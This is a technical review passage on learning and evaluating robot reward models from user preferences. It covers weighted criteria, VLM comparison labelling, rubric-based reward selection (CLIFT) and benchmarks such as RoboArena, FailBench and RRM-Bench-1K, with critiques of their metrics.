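Instead of requesting a score on each criterion, a user can say how much each one matters. Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, do this for a simulated robot that looks for objects in a house. The researchers wrote formulas for five criteria: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, seeing many objects, and safety. The reward is a weighted sum:

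r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₅r₅

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Training draws new weights for each episode and gives them to the policy as an input, so one policy learns to serve many users. In a version with three criteria, a robot searching at midnight near a sleeping child might use weights of 0 for time, 0.3 for exploration and 0.7 for safety. For a user in a hurry, all the weight could go to time.

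The researchers infer the weights from a demonstration, comparisons or a written instruction, so the user doesn't have to supply numbers. They then measure the cosine similarity between the inferred weights and weights that experts chose.

| What the user gives | Number | Similarity to experts' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 | 0.71 |
| Comparison of two rollouts | 50 | 0.36 |
| Comparison of two rollouts | 500 | 0.90 |
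| Comparison of two groups of two rollouts | 25 | 0.94 |
| Written instruction, interpreted by ChatGPT | 1 | 0.61 |

These similarities are less impressive than they look, because with five criteria a guess of equal weights always scores at least 1/√5, or 0.45. The answer from 50 ordinary comparisons was worse than that guess. Comparing groups worked much better. The rollouts in each group come from the same weights, which makes the difference between the groups easier to see, and 25 such comparisons involve the same 100 videos as 50 ordinary ones.

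People judged which of two rollouts suited a scenario better. They chose the one made for that scenario 65% of the time when the weights came from group comparisons and 55% of the time when they came from ordinary comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. So even weights close to the experts' produced behaviour that people matched to its scenario only some of the time.

This approach has far less to learn about each user than FPL, because it represents a user's preferences with five numbers. But someone has to write a formula for each criterion, which is hard for "hygiene" or "quality of plating". The weighted sum also assumes that a gain on one criterion can always make up for a loss on another.

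A weighted sum can also rule out some reasonable compromises. Suppose a robot can score 10 for speed and 0 for care, 0 for speed and 10 for care, or 4 for each. If speed has weight w and care has weight 1 − w, these options are worth 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the extremes is always worth at least 5, so the compromise never has the highest total. But no other option beats it on both criteria, so it is on the Pareto front, which *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) defines as the set of best possible compromises. A user can ask a reward-conditioned policy for 4 and 4 directly.

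### Who settles a conflict between criteria

With FPL, whoever writes the requested scores decides how to trade speed against care, whereas with a fixed scoring formula, its designers decide. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) starts a completed task at 5 points and an incomplete one at 4 times the share of steps achieved. It then subtracts 0.5 for minor harm or 2 for severe harm, 0.5 for one or two retries or 1 for more, and 1 if the robot fails in a way it can't recover from. By this rule, completing a task with severe harm earns 3 points, the same as stopping harmlessly three-quarters of the way through, though a user whose belongings could be damaged may not consider these outcomes equal.

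The researchers tuned these penalties using people's feedback on sample scores. The formula matched people's overall preferences 80% of the time, while two people agreed 88% of the time. In some of the disagreements, the annotators had missed a brief retry or harmful event, which supports asking about such events separately. But when RoboArena's evaluators had called two successful rollouts equivalent, the formula gave the rollouts equal scores only 35% of the time. Retries and minor harm caused most of the differences in score. The evaluators may have noticed these events and not cared, and recording an event separately doesn't show how much it matters to the user.

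A user may also be unable to decide. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that this is a sign of conflicting criteria, not a failed answer to throw away. They extend the Bradley-Terry model to four answers: A is better, B is better, they are equivalent, or they can't be compared. Let δ list the differences between A and B on each of d criteria. Each answer gets a score:

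- A is better: half the sum of δ
- B is better: minus half the sum of δ
- Equivalent: α
- Can't be compared: γ√d × (standard deviation of δ) + β

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. For the toast, δ = (2, −2), because the spatula is better on hygiene and worse on holding. With α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1, the probability of "can't be compared" is 82%. If one rollout were better by 2 on both criteria, the user would choose it with probability 73%. The model therefore learns from "can't be compared" that the rollouts differ in opposing ways, and from a tie that they hardly differ. However, Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the behaviour they want gives a convex loss, so training is harder and can settle on a poor solution.

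Pursuing a preference more aggressively can also make a robot less reliable. When Rho and colleagues pushed a simulated robot far from its usual behaviour, its task success rate fell by 20% to 30%. In FPL, a user who would accept a slightly less careful robot in return for fewer failures needs to express this by including completion among the criteria.

People who share a robot may want opposite things. *PrefMoE* (2026) learns several reward models from conflicting labels and combines them for each rollout, which makes the reward less sensitive to the conflict but doesn't determine whose preference should win. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) presents a procedure that checks whether one user likes an option that another dislikes, then weighs their arguments to select a winning preference. With a separate reward for each criterion, a household could at least see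 that its members agree about hygiene and disagree only about speed.

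## Adapting a pretrained vision-language model to a user's preferences

FPL and Robometer both train a VLM on large numbers of comparisons, but a pretrained VLM already encodes some of what people want from a robot. In *Task Success is not Enough*, Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) collected 114 cases of household behaviour that reached the goal in a way people would object to, such as handing someone scissors with the points towards them. They wrote a short narration of each video and gave GPT-4 only the text. GPT-4 identified the objectionable step and explained the problem in 110 cases. The narrations made this easier by describing the relevant events, but the result suggests that the model has learned a lot about what people dislike.

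A VLM also accepts written instructions. A user who wants the chips kept intact can write "hold the bag by its edge" instead of answering comparisons until the preference becomes clear.

A VLM can't judge by a particular user's standard unless someone supplies it. Tian and colleagues make this objection to GVL, whose scores reflect generic criteria from pretraining. VLMs are also poor at judging small physical differences. According to *Beyond Pixels* (2026), their scores are useful for coarse judgments but aren't calibrated from one robot state to the next, so a policy trained on them can learn the wrong behavior from small inconsistencies. Lee and colleagues found that VLMs are much worse at judging robot tasks than at judging images or text.

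### Labels from pairs of images

An early way to get a reward from a VLM was to embed the image and the written goal, then use the cosine similarity of the two embeddings as the reward. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, found that such rewards solved only the easiest of their seven simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart. Their own method asks a VLM for comparisons and trains a small reward network on the answers:

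1. The policy practises the task, and the program stores the camera images.
2. The program draws random pairs of images and sends each pair to the VLM with a description of the goal. The first prompt asks for an analysis of how well each image achieves the goal.
3. A second prompt includes that analysis and asks for a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, or −1 if there is no discernible difference.
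4. The program discards the pairs labelled −1 and trains the reward network on the others with the Bradley-Terry loss, treating each image as a one-frame video.
5. It rescores all the stored experience with the new reward, and the policy continues training.

Wang and colleagues also tried asking the vision-language model (VLM) to score each image between 0 and 1. For opening a drawer, most of the scores were probably 0, and the reward network learned to predict 0 everywhere. In the training data for *TrustRoboReward*, the teacher model's scores ranked 20% of pairs in the opposite order from its comparisons, and the comparisons agreed better with human rankings. However, *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that asking for ratings makes better use of a VLM than asking for comparisons.

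On six of the seven tasks, policies trained with RL-VLM-F did at least as well as policies trained on comparisons from the simulator's own reward. The RL-VLM-F policies did better at sweeping a cube into a hole. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the simulator's reward gives credit for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

These results concern task completion, and several details of the method make it unsuitable for learning how a user wants a task done. The VLM's labels were most accurate when the two images differed greatly in progress. Images of an edge grip and a squeeze can show equal progress, so the labels for such a pair are the least reliable. If the VLM returns −1 for the pair, the program discards it and the reward network learns nothing about grips from it. In the three tasks with a robot arm, Wang and colleagues also made the arm transparent to focus the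 VLM on the object, so the images would not show how the gripper was holding a chip bag.

In RL-VLM-F, the VLM assigns labels based on its interpretation of a goal that the researchers wrote. That goal can include a preference if it is visible in the images, such as moving a glass of water without spilling any. Where the goal leaves something unspecified, the labels depend on the VLM's training, and Wang and colleagues warn that the reward and the policy may inherit the VLM's biases.

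### Showing the path

A single image can't show the route the gripper took, so *VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) draws the gripper's path on the last image of each rollout. It projects the gripper's recorded positions onto the image using the camera's known position and focal length, and the line darkens from bright yellow at the start to a deeper tone at the end. When two rollouts ended in nearly identical states, GPT-4o's labels matched the simulator's reward 68% of the time without the paths and 84% with them.

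For a user who wants the arm to stay away from an espresso machine, this is an easy way to make the relevant difference visible. It wouldn't help much with the chip bag, because the arm can follow almost the same path with either grip. Singh and colleagues also note that the drawings are harder to produce when something blocks the view or the camera is at an unusual angle.

VARP adds a second term to the reward model's loss:

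loss = Bradley-Terry loss − λ × (average return of the current policy's rollouts)

where λ sets the strength of the second term. Singh and colleagues intend this term to keep the reward in line with what the robot can achieve. With both changes, success rates rose from below 50% to around 80%. As written, however, minimising the loss raises the learned reward of whatever the robot currently does. If the robot usually squeezes the bag, the second term pushes the reward for squeezing up, against any comparisons that favour the edge grip.

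### Training a specialised labeller

Instead of querying a general VLM, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *VLP*, train a model to label videos of simulated robots. The model takes a video and an instruction and outputs one score, and the video with the higher score wins the comparison. The training videos come from scripts, so nobody has to compare them. An expert rollout completes the task, a medium one stops after half of its stages, and a random one consists of random actions. Liu and colleagues build three kinds of pairs:

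| Videos | Instruction | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Two from the same task | From that task | The more complete rollout wins |
| Two from the same task | From another task | Tie |
| One each from two tasks | From one of the two | The video that matches the instruction wins |

Under the last rule, random movements in the right task ranked above an expert performance of the wrong task. The model's labels agreed with scripted labels 93% of the time for pressing a button, 96% for closing a drawer, and 100% for closing a door and for closing a faucet.

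This accuracy measures agreement with the people who wrote the scripts, who judged only how much of the task the robot completed. Robometer's training pairs have the same limitation. To teach the model about grips, someone would have to write a script for each grip and decide which grip should rank higher.

### Ranking several images at once

A VLM doesn't get tired, so it can rank several images in one query. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, train a reward network on such rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the best image is chosen first, then the best of those left, and so on. For images with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is

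[e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰)] × [e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰)] ≈ 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49

With two images, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry. As in direct reward prediction, a ranking can also be split into pairs.

Katkuri and colleagues compared these options on three simulated tasks, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the VLM and five training runs per method. Each method labelled four pairs or groups of images per round. The last row is an oracle baseline, presumably trained on the simulator's own reward.

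| Labels | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, with RL-VLM-F's two prompts | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Pairs, with one prompt | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings of four, Plackett-Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of four, split into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Oracle | 86% | 100% | 88% |

The differences between the VLM methods are small compared with the variation between runs. After correcting for multiple tests, Katkuri and colleagues found no significant difference between Plackett-Luce and splitting the rankings into pairs, across all three tasks and ranking sizes. The gap to the oracle is much larger for the door and the button. A ranking of four contains six times as many pairwise judgments as a single pair, so the number of labels may not be the main problem.

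Their experience with the VLM suggests another explanation. They had to try several tasks and camera settings to find ones that worked, because the VLMs were sensitive to the view and struggled especially with grasping. They also made the robot transparent. A smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful policy on the task they tried. Longer rankings would therefore help little with a preference about grips until the VLM can see and reliably judge the grip.

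### Sending doubtful pairs to a person

*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri et al., 2025) combines VLM labels with a smaller number of human ones. The VLM first labels every pair. The method then calculates the usual loss for each label, −ln p, where p is the probability the reward network being trained gives that label. It keeps labels with a low loss, reverses those with a very high loss, and sends a random sample of the pairs in between to a person to label. It uses the human labels to train both the reward network and two small layers added to the VLM.

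On simulated manipulation tasks, this method needed about half as many human labels as earlier methods to reach comparable success. But it could easily miss a user's preference, because the reward network learns mostly from the VLM's labels and will tend to repeat any consistent bias in them. If the VLM consistently favours squeezing the bag because that looks more secure, the network will learn the same preference, −ln p will be low, and the user will never see those pairs. The method is therefore better at catching erratic labels than labels that consistently differ from the user's preferences. An engineer could guard against consistent bias by also sending the user some pairs on which the VLM and the network agree.

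### Criticism in words

A VLM can also comment on a video directly. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4V up to 30 frames and the task instruction, and asked it to identify any undesirable, potentially harmful or risky behaviour. Their test set contained 175 videos of 51 household tasks. In most of the videos, a person used a grabber tool that resembles a robot's gripper, which was safer than making a robot misbehave.

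On videos that showed bad behaviour, GPT-4V found 69% of the annotated problems (recall), and 62% of its criticisms were valid (precision). Most of the errors were visual. Its 262 criticisms included 116 cases where the model described something that hadn't happened.

These figures exclude the good videos, on which GPT-4V did much worse. It criticised 93% of the bad videos and 94% of the good ones, so whether it criticised a video was useless for telling them apart. Using the criticisms to filter rollouts would discard nearly all of them.

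To find out how much of the problem was visual, people checked each criticism and told the model which events hadn't occurred. Precision rose to 98%, but recall fell to 63% because the model usually deleted a faulty criticism instead of correcting it. With this feedback, the model judged 98% of the good videos correctly. These results are a best case because people did the checking. Guan and colleagues propose replacing them with specialised vision models, depth cameras, sound or force readings. A force reading would be particularly useful for the chip bag.

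Comparing two videos worked better than critiquing each one separately, but only for some pairs. When one video was good and the other bad, GPT-4V chose the good one 96% of the time. Given a good video and its mirror image, which should tie, it rated them equal only 4% of the time and otherwise labeled one perfect and the other flawed. It never rated two videos with the same fault as equal. Comparisons from such a model could teach a reward network to avoid obvious mistakes, but comparisons between two acceptable rollouts would add false preferences.

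The critic's standard is a general idea of good behaviour, and the annotators who decided which criticisms were valid also applied common preferences. Such a standard covers handing over scissors safely, but not a user's wish to have the small plate on the left, unless the prompt mentions it.

In a small demonstration, Guan and colleagues used the criticisms to improve a real robot's behaviour without training a reward model. A language model wrote the robot's control program and revised it after each criticism. The robot stopped crushing a piece of bread after about five revisions and put down a knife gently after two. When it moved a spoon from a sauce jar, the criticism was that sauce had dripped on the counter, with no mention that the robot should have waited for the spoon to drip into the jar first. The revised program therefore changed the spoon's path but still moved it immediately.

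The accuracy figures are for GPT-4V as of January 2024, and newer models should do better. But Katkuri and colleagues had trouble with grasping in 2026, which suggests that seeing fine physical detail is still difficult.

### Letting comparisons choose the reward

In the methods described so far, people correct a VLM's labels or criticisms one at a time, if at all. *CLIFT*, from July 2026, instead has a VLM propose several complete reward sequences for each rollout and uses human comparisons to choose among them. It then trains a reusable reward model on the chosen sequences.

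The prompt has three parts for the user to fill in. For the chip bag, they might be:

| Part of the prompt | Possible text |
|---|---|
| Task | Pick up the bag of chips and hold it above the table |
| Rubric, from 0 to 100 | 20: gripper next to the bag. 60: fingers closed on the bag's edge. 100: bag held clear of the table by its edge |
| Hard failures | Fingers pressing on the middle of the bag. Bag lying on the floor |

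The VLM receives the frames in shuffled order, as in GVL, and returns a one-sentence description and a score for each, interpolating between the rubric's levels. If a frame shows a hard failure, its score must be 0 even if the robot has reached a later stage of the task.

A user can state a preference directly in the prompt, but only in terms of what a single frame shows. A user who wants the bread put away before the can would have to write this as a hard failure, such as "can in its box while the bread is still outside". Speed and smoothness are harder to express because the prompt instructs the VLM to ignore frame order. Brief failures also lower the total score only slightly. A 32-frame rollout that averages 60 points per frame totals 1,920, and a collision visible in two frames removes only about 120.

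The human comparisons used a mix of demonstrations, including failed ones, and rollouts from the robot's first policy. One expert watched 100 pairs from three synchronised camera views. In each pair, the expert chose the rollout that did the task better, with cleaner grasps, smoother motion and safer contact.

GPT-5.5 then generated 12 reward sequences for each rollout, with enough randomness to make them differ. The researchers selected one sequence per rollout so that the total rewards agreed with as many of the expert's choices as possible.

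### A small selection example

Suppose the user prefers video A, where the robot holds the bag by its edge, to video B, where it squeezes the middle. The VLM proposes three score sequences for each video, each with one score for the reach, the grip and the lift. (The rubric here covers only picking up the bag and doesn't mention the grip.)

| Candidate | Reach | Grip | Lift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
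| A1 | 20 | 60 | 90 | 170 |
| A2 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 140 |
| A3 | 10 | 50 | 90 | 150 |
| B1 | 20 | 60 | 100 | 180 |
| B2 | 0 | 60 | 95 | 155 |
| B3 | 20 | 10 | 90 | 120 |

A has the higher total in four of the nine combinations: A1 with B2, and any of A's candidates with B3. B1 is ruled out because its total is higher than that of every candidate for A.

A1 with B3 fits the user's choice for the right reason, since B3 gives the squeeze a low score. A1 with B2 fits the choice just as well, but B2 gives the squeeze the same 60 points that A1 gives the edge grip. B2's total is lower only because the VLM gave the reach a 0, perhaps by mistake. The selection rule compares totals, so it does not favor B3 over B2.

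The difference matters when the selected scores train a reward model. If the reach looks the same in both videos, a network that minimises squared error will score it halfway between the two targets, which is 10 for A1 and B2. The learned totals are then 10 + 60 + 90 = 160 for A and 10 + 60 + 95 = 165 for B. The model therefore scores the squeeze higher, even though the sequences it was trained on matched the user's preference.

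With 12 candidates per rollout, agreement is even easier. The 100 pairs contained about 200 rollouts, so most rollouts appeared in only one pair. For such a pair, the rule succeeds if just one of A's totals exceeds one of B's. Even if the VLM's totals were random, it would fail only when all 12 of A's totals were below all 12 of B's, which would happen about once in 2.7 million pairs. High agreement after selection is therefore almost guaranteed and provides no evidence that the rewards are good.

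Using the same rollouts in more pairs would make the test stricter. With 100 comparisons of 40 rollouts, each rollout would appear in five pairs on average, and its selected total would have to fit all five answers. The engineer should also keep some comparisons out of the selection and use them to check the trained model.

Another option is to edit the scores instead of choosing among them. *TrustRoboReward* does this for whole-video grades, changing them as little as possible to match the order given by comparisons. For example, if the comparisons rank four videos from worst to best and their grades are 1, 3, 2 and 5, the middle two grades are in the wrong order. The method replaces both with their average, 2.5, and rounds it to 3. The same procedure would work with a user's comparisons in place of the teacher model's.

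### The trained model and the robot results

*CLIFT* uses the selected sequences to fine-tune Qwen3-VL, an open VLM, to predict the score at each step. It takes 32 frames from each of roughly 200 rollouts, giving about 6,400 scored frames based on only 100 human answers. One model serves all three tasks, so that what it learns about grasp quality, smoothness and safety might carry over between them. The expert's comparisons influence which scores are used for training, but the VLM produces every score using the rubric's criteria. The resulting reward therefore combines the preferences of the expert and the rubric's author with the VLM's own tendencies.

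The robot was a Unitree G1 humanoid controlled by Gemini Robotics On-Device, a model that outside users can fine-tune only by submitting training data. The reward model scored the robot's rollouts, and the researchers used the scores to mark which stretches of behaviour were better than others from similar situations. After two rounds of practice and fine-tuning, the success rate rose from 93% to 100% at packing a box, from 70% to 98% at inserting a bottle into a cup carrier, and from 53% to 96% at passing a plate from one hand to the other. Each figure comes from 100 attempts.

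These are large improvements for 100 comparisons, but it's unclear how much the comparisons contributed. The researchers didn't train a policy with randomly chosen candidates or the average of all 12, so the VLM's scores might have worked nearly as well without any human input. They also graded each attempt only as a success or failure, so the results don't show whether the robot's grasps, motion or contact improved in the ways the expert wanted.

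## Testing a reward model against human judgments

The success rates of CLIFT's robots are only indirect evidence about its reward model. A more direct test is to have people judge rollouts that the model has never seen and check whether the model's scores agree with their judgments. Researchers measure agreement in several ways, and a model can do perfectly on one measure and fail completely on another.

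### What each measure can show

Value-order correlation compares a model's scores with the order of the frames in successful videos. It doesn't show whether the scores depend on the images. Liang and colleagues included a control that outputs only the elapsed time, without using the video. Its value-order correlation was 1.000, higher than that of any real evaluator in their study.

Correlation within a video compares the model's score for each frame with a reference value. The RAPL experiments used the true reward as the reference. This comparison can show whether the score falls when something goes wrong, but on a real robot someone has to construct the reference. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, built one for 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles. They marked the stages of each task and the frames that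 contain errors, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. Their reference rises through each stage and falls during an error, no faster than it had been rising. If progress has been rising by one percentage point per frame and stands at 50%, a 20-frame error takes it down to 30%. The size of the drop depends on how long the error lasts, regardless of how much a user minds it. Errors are also rare, covering 461 of the 584,348 frames with stage labels in the parcel recordings, so a model could miss every error and still correlate almost perfectly with the reference.

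Neither correlation compares one rollout with another. To do that, a tester reduces each rollout to a single number, such as its return or final score, and checks whether the model orders the rollouts as people do. Kendall's τ measures agreement across a group of rollouts, and preference-ordering accuracy is the share of pairs that the model ranks as people do. In their 2026 position paper, Tian and colleagues compute this accuracy for each task from every pair of rollouts to which a person gave different scores. They count the model as right if its totals differ in the same direction as the person's scores, and as wrong if its totals are tied. A pair scored 51 and 50 counts as much as a pair scored 100 and 0.

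Suppose each frame's score is its position in the video, so the first frame gets 1, the second gets 2, and so on. This invented example applies that score to three attempts at the chip bag. The third column ranks the frames within each video by true reward, with 1 the lowest.

| Rollout | Frames | Frames ranked by true reward | Value-order correlation | Correlation with true reward | Return | User's grade |
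|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge grip, lifted | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 90 |
| Squeeze, lifted | 5 | 2, 3, 1, 4, 5 | 1 | 0.70 | 15 | 60 |
| Edge grip, lifted, then dropped | 6 | 1, 2, 5, 6, 4, 3 | 1 | 0.49 | 21 | 10 |

The frame counter has a perfect value-order correlation and an average within-video correlation of 0.73. But its returns rank the three rollouts in reverse order of preference, so its preference-ordering accuracy is 0.

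### Adding up scores over time

The frame counter gets the order wrong because longer videos have higher totals, and a real reward model can have the same problem. Tian and colleagues add up a model's scores for all the frames of a rollout. In their prompt for GVL, which scores shuffled frames with a general VLM, they ask for a number from 0 to 100 for each frame, so an extra frame never lowers the total. A quick success with scores of 0, 50 and 100 totals 150, while a robot that stalls at 0, 20, 40, 40, 40 and 40 totals 180.

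Averaging would fix this example (50 against 30), but it has its own bias. If the frame counter divides each frame's number by the length of the video, T, its scores add up to (T + 1)/2, or 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5 for the three chip-bag rollouts, and every pair is still wrong. The averages are (T + 1)/(2T), or about 0.63, 0.60 and 0.58, and every pair is right. The final scores are all 1, so all three pairs are ties, which count as mistakes. The frame counter uses nothing from the images, yet its accuracy is 0% or 100% depending on how the tester combines each video's scores into one number.

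The position paper's formula sums over frames without correcting for length, so some of the models' disagreement with people could come from the summing. This would matter little if every rollout contributed the same number of frames, because the sum would then be a fixed multiple of the average. A tester can check for a length effect by ranking the rollouts by length alone, shortest first and then longest first, and comparing the accuracy of each ranking with the model's. If the robot is going to maximise the sum, a bias towards long rollouts is a real fault in the reward, and the tester shouldn't hide it by averaging.

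### Three reward models on RoboArena

Tian and colleagues took their human judgments from *RoboArena* (2025), a network whose evaluators choose their own tasks and scenes and compare policies without knowing which policy is which. In each trial, the evaluator writes an instruction and the robot attempts it under several policies from similar starting positions. The evaluator then scores each attempt, says which of two was better, and explains why.

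The position paper uses 723 of these tasks, each with two to six rollouts, which give at most one pair for a task with two rollouts and 15 for a task with six. The researchers tested three reward models: ReWiND, which learns from successful and rewound videos; GVL, with GPT-5 as its VLM; and Robo-Dopamine, a VLM fine-tuned to predict progress. Robo-Dopamine also needs an image of the goal, which the researchers took from the end of a successful rollout. They then removed that rollout from the test.

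On the 427 pick-and-place tasks, the models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs the same way the evaluators did, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell as the tasks required more careful execution. It was in the low to mid 60s, in percent, for reorienting objects (68 tasks) and pouring (30), and between 52% and 62% for using tools (47). The other task types were pushing or pulling, opening or closing, and stacking.

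The tool-use figures are imprecise. If each of the 47 tasks supplied one pair, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, so even a score of 62% might be no better than chance. More rollouts per task would narrow the margin, but by less than the number of pairs suggests, because pairs from the same task aren't independent. The decline from pick-and-place to tool use is harder to attribute to chance, since it affected all three models.

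Disagreement among people also limits these figures. In R2S-Eval, pairs of annotators judging robot videos agreed about 86% of the time on average. If people agree less about tool use than about moving a block, that accounts for part of the decline. Tian and colleagues treat each evaluator's scores as the truth, so the accuracies they report can't separate the model's errors from human disagreement.

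Tian and colleagues conclude that the models systematically over-reward, giving high scores to behaviour people would reject. Preference-ordering accuracy alone can't establish this, because a model that gets a pair wrong may have scored the worse rollout too high or the better one too low. The direct evidence is the videos of the lid hitting the bowl and the nuts spilling, in which scores kept rising. These videos are persuasive, but they don't show how often the models over-reward.

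*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 VLM-based judges could tell if a robot had succeeded in 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, including 100 attempts from RoboArena. It scored them by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge identifies, so guessing gives 0.5. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, and no judge scored above 0.73 on the RoboArena attempts. An analysis of one model's reasoning found that the model, Gemma-4-31B, leaned towards "success" when the evidence was unclear. But two of the models specially trained to detect robot failures answered "failure" almost regardless of the video. Over-rewarding is therefore common but not universal, and a tester has to count false successes and false failures separately.

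### Giving the model examples of failure

Tian and colleagues attribute the over-rewarding to a shortage of recorded failures, and they tested a remedy that requires no retraining. They added examples of bad behaviour to GVL's prompt, in three versions:

- Text only. A language model summarised the RoboArena evaluators' comments on a task into a short list of common failures, such as grasping the right object but failing to release it.
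- Text and video. Frames from a real failure accompanied each description.
- Text, video and scores. The prompt also showed what score each frame of a bad rollout should get.

RoboArena has no frame-by-frame scores, so the researchers used GVL to generate them. They queried it ten times for each pair of rollouts and kept scores whose totals agreed with the evaluator's preference. They then used the less-preferred rollout's scores as the example. Like the similar selection step in CLIFT, this method can keep scores that are low in the wrong frames, as long as the totals agree with the evaluator.

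Text alone made little difference, even though GVL's basic prompt already asked for low scores for undesired or unsafe behaviour. Adding video raised accuracy by about 8% on pick-and-place and push-or-pull tasks, where failures are usually obvious, such as a missed grasp or the wrong object. Video didn't help with tool use, but the version with scores produced a gain of about 10% on both tool use and pouring. In one example, a robot dropped a whiteboard wiper partway through the task, and GVL's score fell sharply at that moment only when the prompt included the scored failure.

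These gains are useful, but they rest on small samples. If each of the 30 pouring tasks supplies one pair, a gain of ten percentage points is only three pairs. GVL's accuracy on tool use was at most 62%, so a ten-point gain would raise it to 72% at best, no higher than the weakest model's accuracy on pick-and-place. The failures in the prompt also came from the same tasks as the test. The experiment therefore shows that examples of failures on a task help, but it doesn't test whether the model would recognise a new kind of failure.

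A written rule may not be enough to teach the model a user's preference. The results suggest recording a few squeezes of the chip bag and showing the model those recordings labeled with low scores.

### Touch, uncertainty and formal rules

Tian and colleagues argue that a reward model needs robot behaviour together with human judgments of how bad it is, and that web data lack this combination. They are responding to the objection that VLMs have already been trained on plenty of accidents from the web, one of several objections to collecting more failures that they consider.

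Another objection is that the models lack information, because cameras don't record force, touch or sound. Tian and colleagues answer that people judge the same behaviour accurately without touch or force readings. This answer is good for a spill or a collision in full view, but weaker where the outcome depends on contact. In *FailBench*, no judge scored above 0.60 on tight-fitting assembly. When Navasardyan and colleagues cropped the images to the region that decides the outcome, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 0.74 to 0.81 on the RoboArena attempts but only from 0.57 to 0.59 on assembly. The RoboArena images therefore contained some evidence the model had missed, but for assembly, and perhaps for crushed chips, a better view of the same images isn't enough.

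A reward model's uncertainty estimates seem worth having, because they can help choose which rollouts to show the user. The model could also defer to a person when its uncertainty is high. But it can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low, so these estimates can't replace examples of failure. Tian and colleagues argue that if a model has been given only examples of good behaviour, it is extremely hard to calibrate how often it will rate bad behaviour as good.

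Finally, an engineer could write the reward as a formal rule. Signal temporal logic, for example, can express "the gripper always stays at least 20 centimetres from the espresso machine" as a rule that a program can check. Tian and colleagues agree that such rules are easier to debug and need less data, but point out that they have been hard to extend to varied real-world situations. They expect rules and learned rewards to complement each other. That seems right for household preferences, because a distance rule is probably better than a learned reward for the espresso machine, but few people could write a rule for a careful grip.

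### Testing whether scores follow the task

*RoboColosseum* (2026) notes that RoboArena uses one type of robot arm, and that its open-ended design makes it hard to vary one factor at a time. RRM-Bench-1K, which Liang and colleagues published in November 2026, allows more controlled comparisons. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots acting on their own, covering 52 tasks and five types of robot. Four sets of videos, called contrast suites, separate a task's requirements from the cues that usually accompany success.

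| Suite | Example | What a good evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Action and effect | The robot wipes the table but the stain remains | Scores it below an attempt that removes the stain |
| Constraint | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket | Scores it below a correct placement |
| Persistence | The robot shelves a book, then knocks the shelf over | Lowers the score when the shelf falls |
| Visibility | The camera doesn't show where the object landed | Reports that it can't judge |

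Annotators marked when each requirement was met or lost. Liang and colleagues used these marks to calculate a reference score for each second, then tested whether 27 evaluators' scores rose and fell with it. Only 1,702 of the 17,381 changes in the reference were falls, so an evaluator that always predicts a rise is usually right. The researchers therefore report a separate F1 score for falls, which combines precision (the share of predicted falls that were real) with recall (the share of real falls that the evaluator detected). They also measured false credit, the share of 34 failed attempts from the first two suites whose final score reached the median for completed attempts at the same task.

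The table gives some of the results. Flora-Rewarder and VLAC-Cut are VLMs fine-tuned to judge robots, and TOPReward uses the probability that a general VLM assigns to the task being complete. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are general models that received each video's frames in order.

| Evaluator | Value-order correlation | Ranking of final scores (Kendall's τ) | F1 for falls | False credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
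| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 | 9% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 | 3% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 | 50% |
| TOPReward | 0.379 | 0.081 | 0.182 | 56% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 | 12% |

(Elapsed time gives every attempt the same final score, so by this definition all failures get full credit.)

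An engineer can't choose an evaluator on one metric alone. The evaluators were best at ranking finished attempts. Given all the attempts at a task, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete one in 85% of cases, compared with 44% for a random choice. It also had the highest F1 of any evaluator for falls, 0.366, but it detected only 24% of them. VLAC-Cut was the best specialised evaluator at detecting falls from a single camera, but it gave half the failed attempts as much credit as a typical success.

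Evaluators had particular trouble with constraints. An object in the wrong basket, unlike a dropped one, looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the instruction. Of 54 falls that followed a placement at the wrong destination, the general VLMs detected at most 35%, even when comparing two frames at a time. None of the evaluators could report that the view was inadequate. When they had to say whether a task had advanced between two frames that didn't show it, six of the seven general VLMs answered "yes" 55% to 99% of the time.

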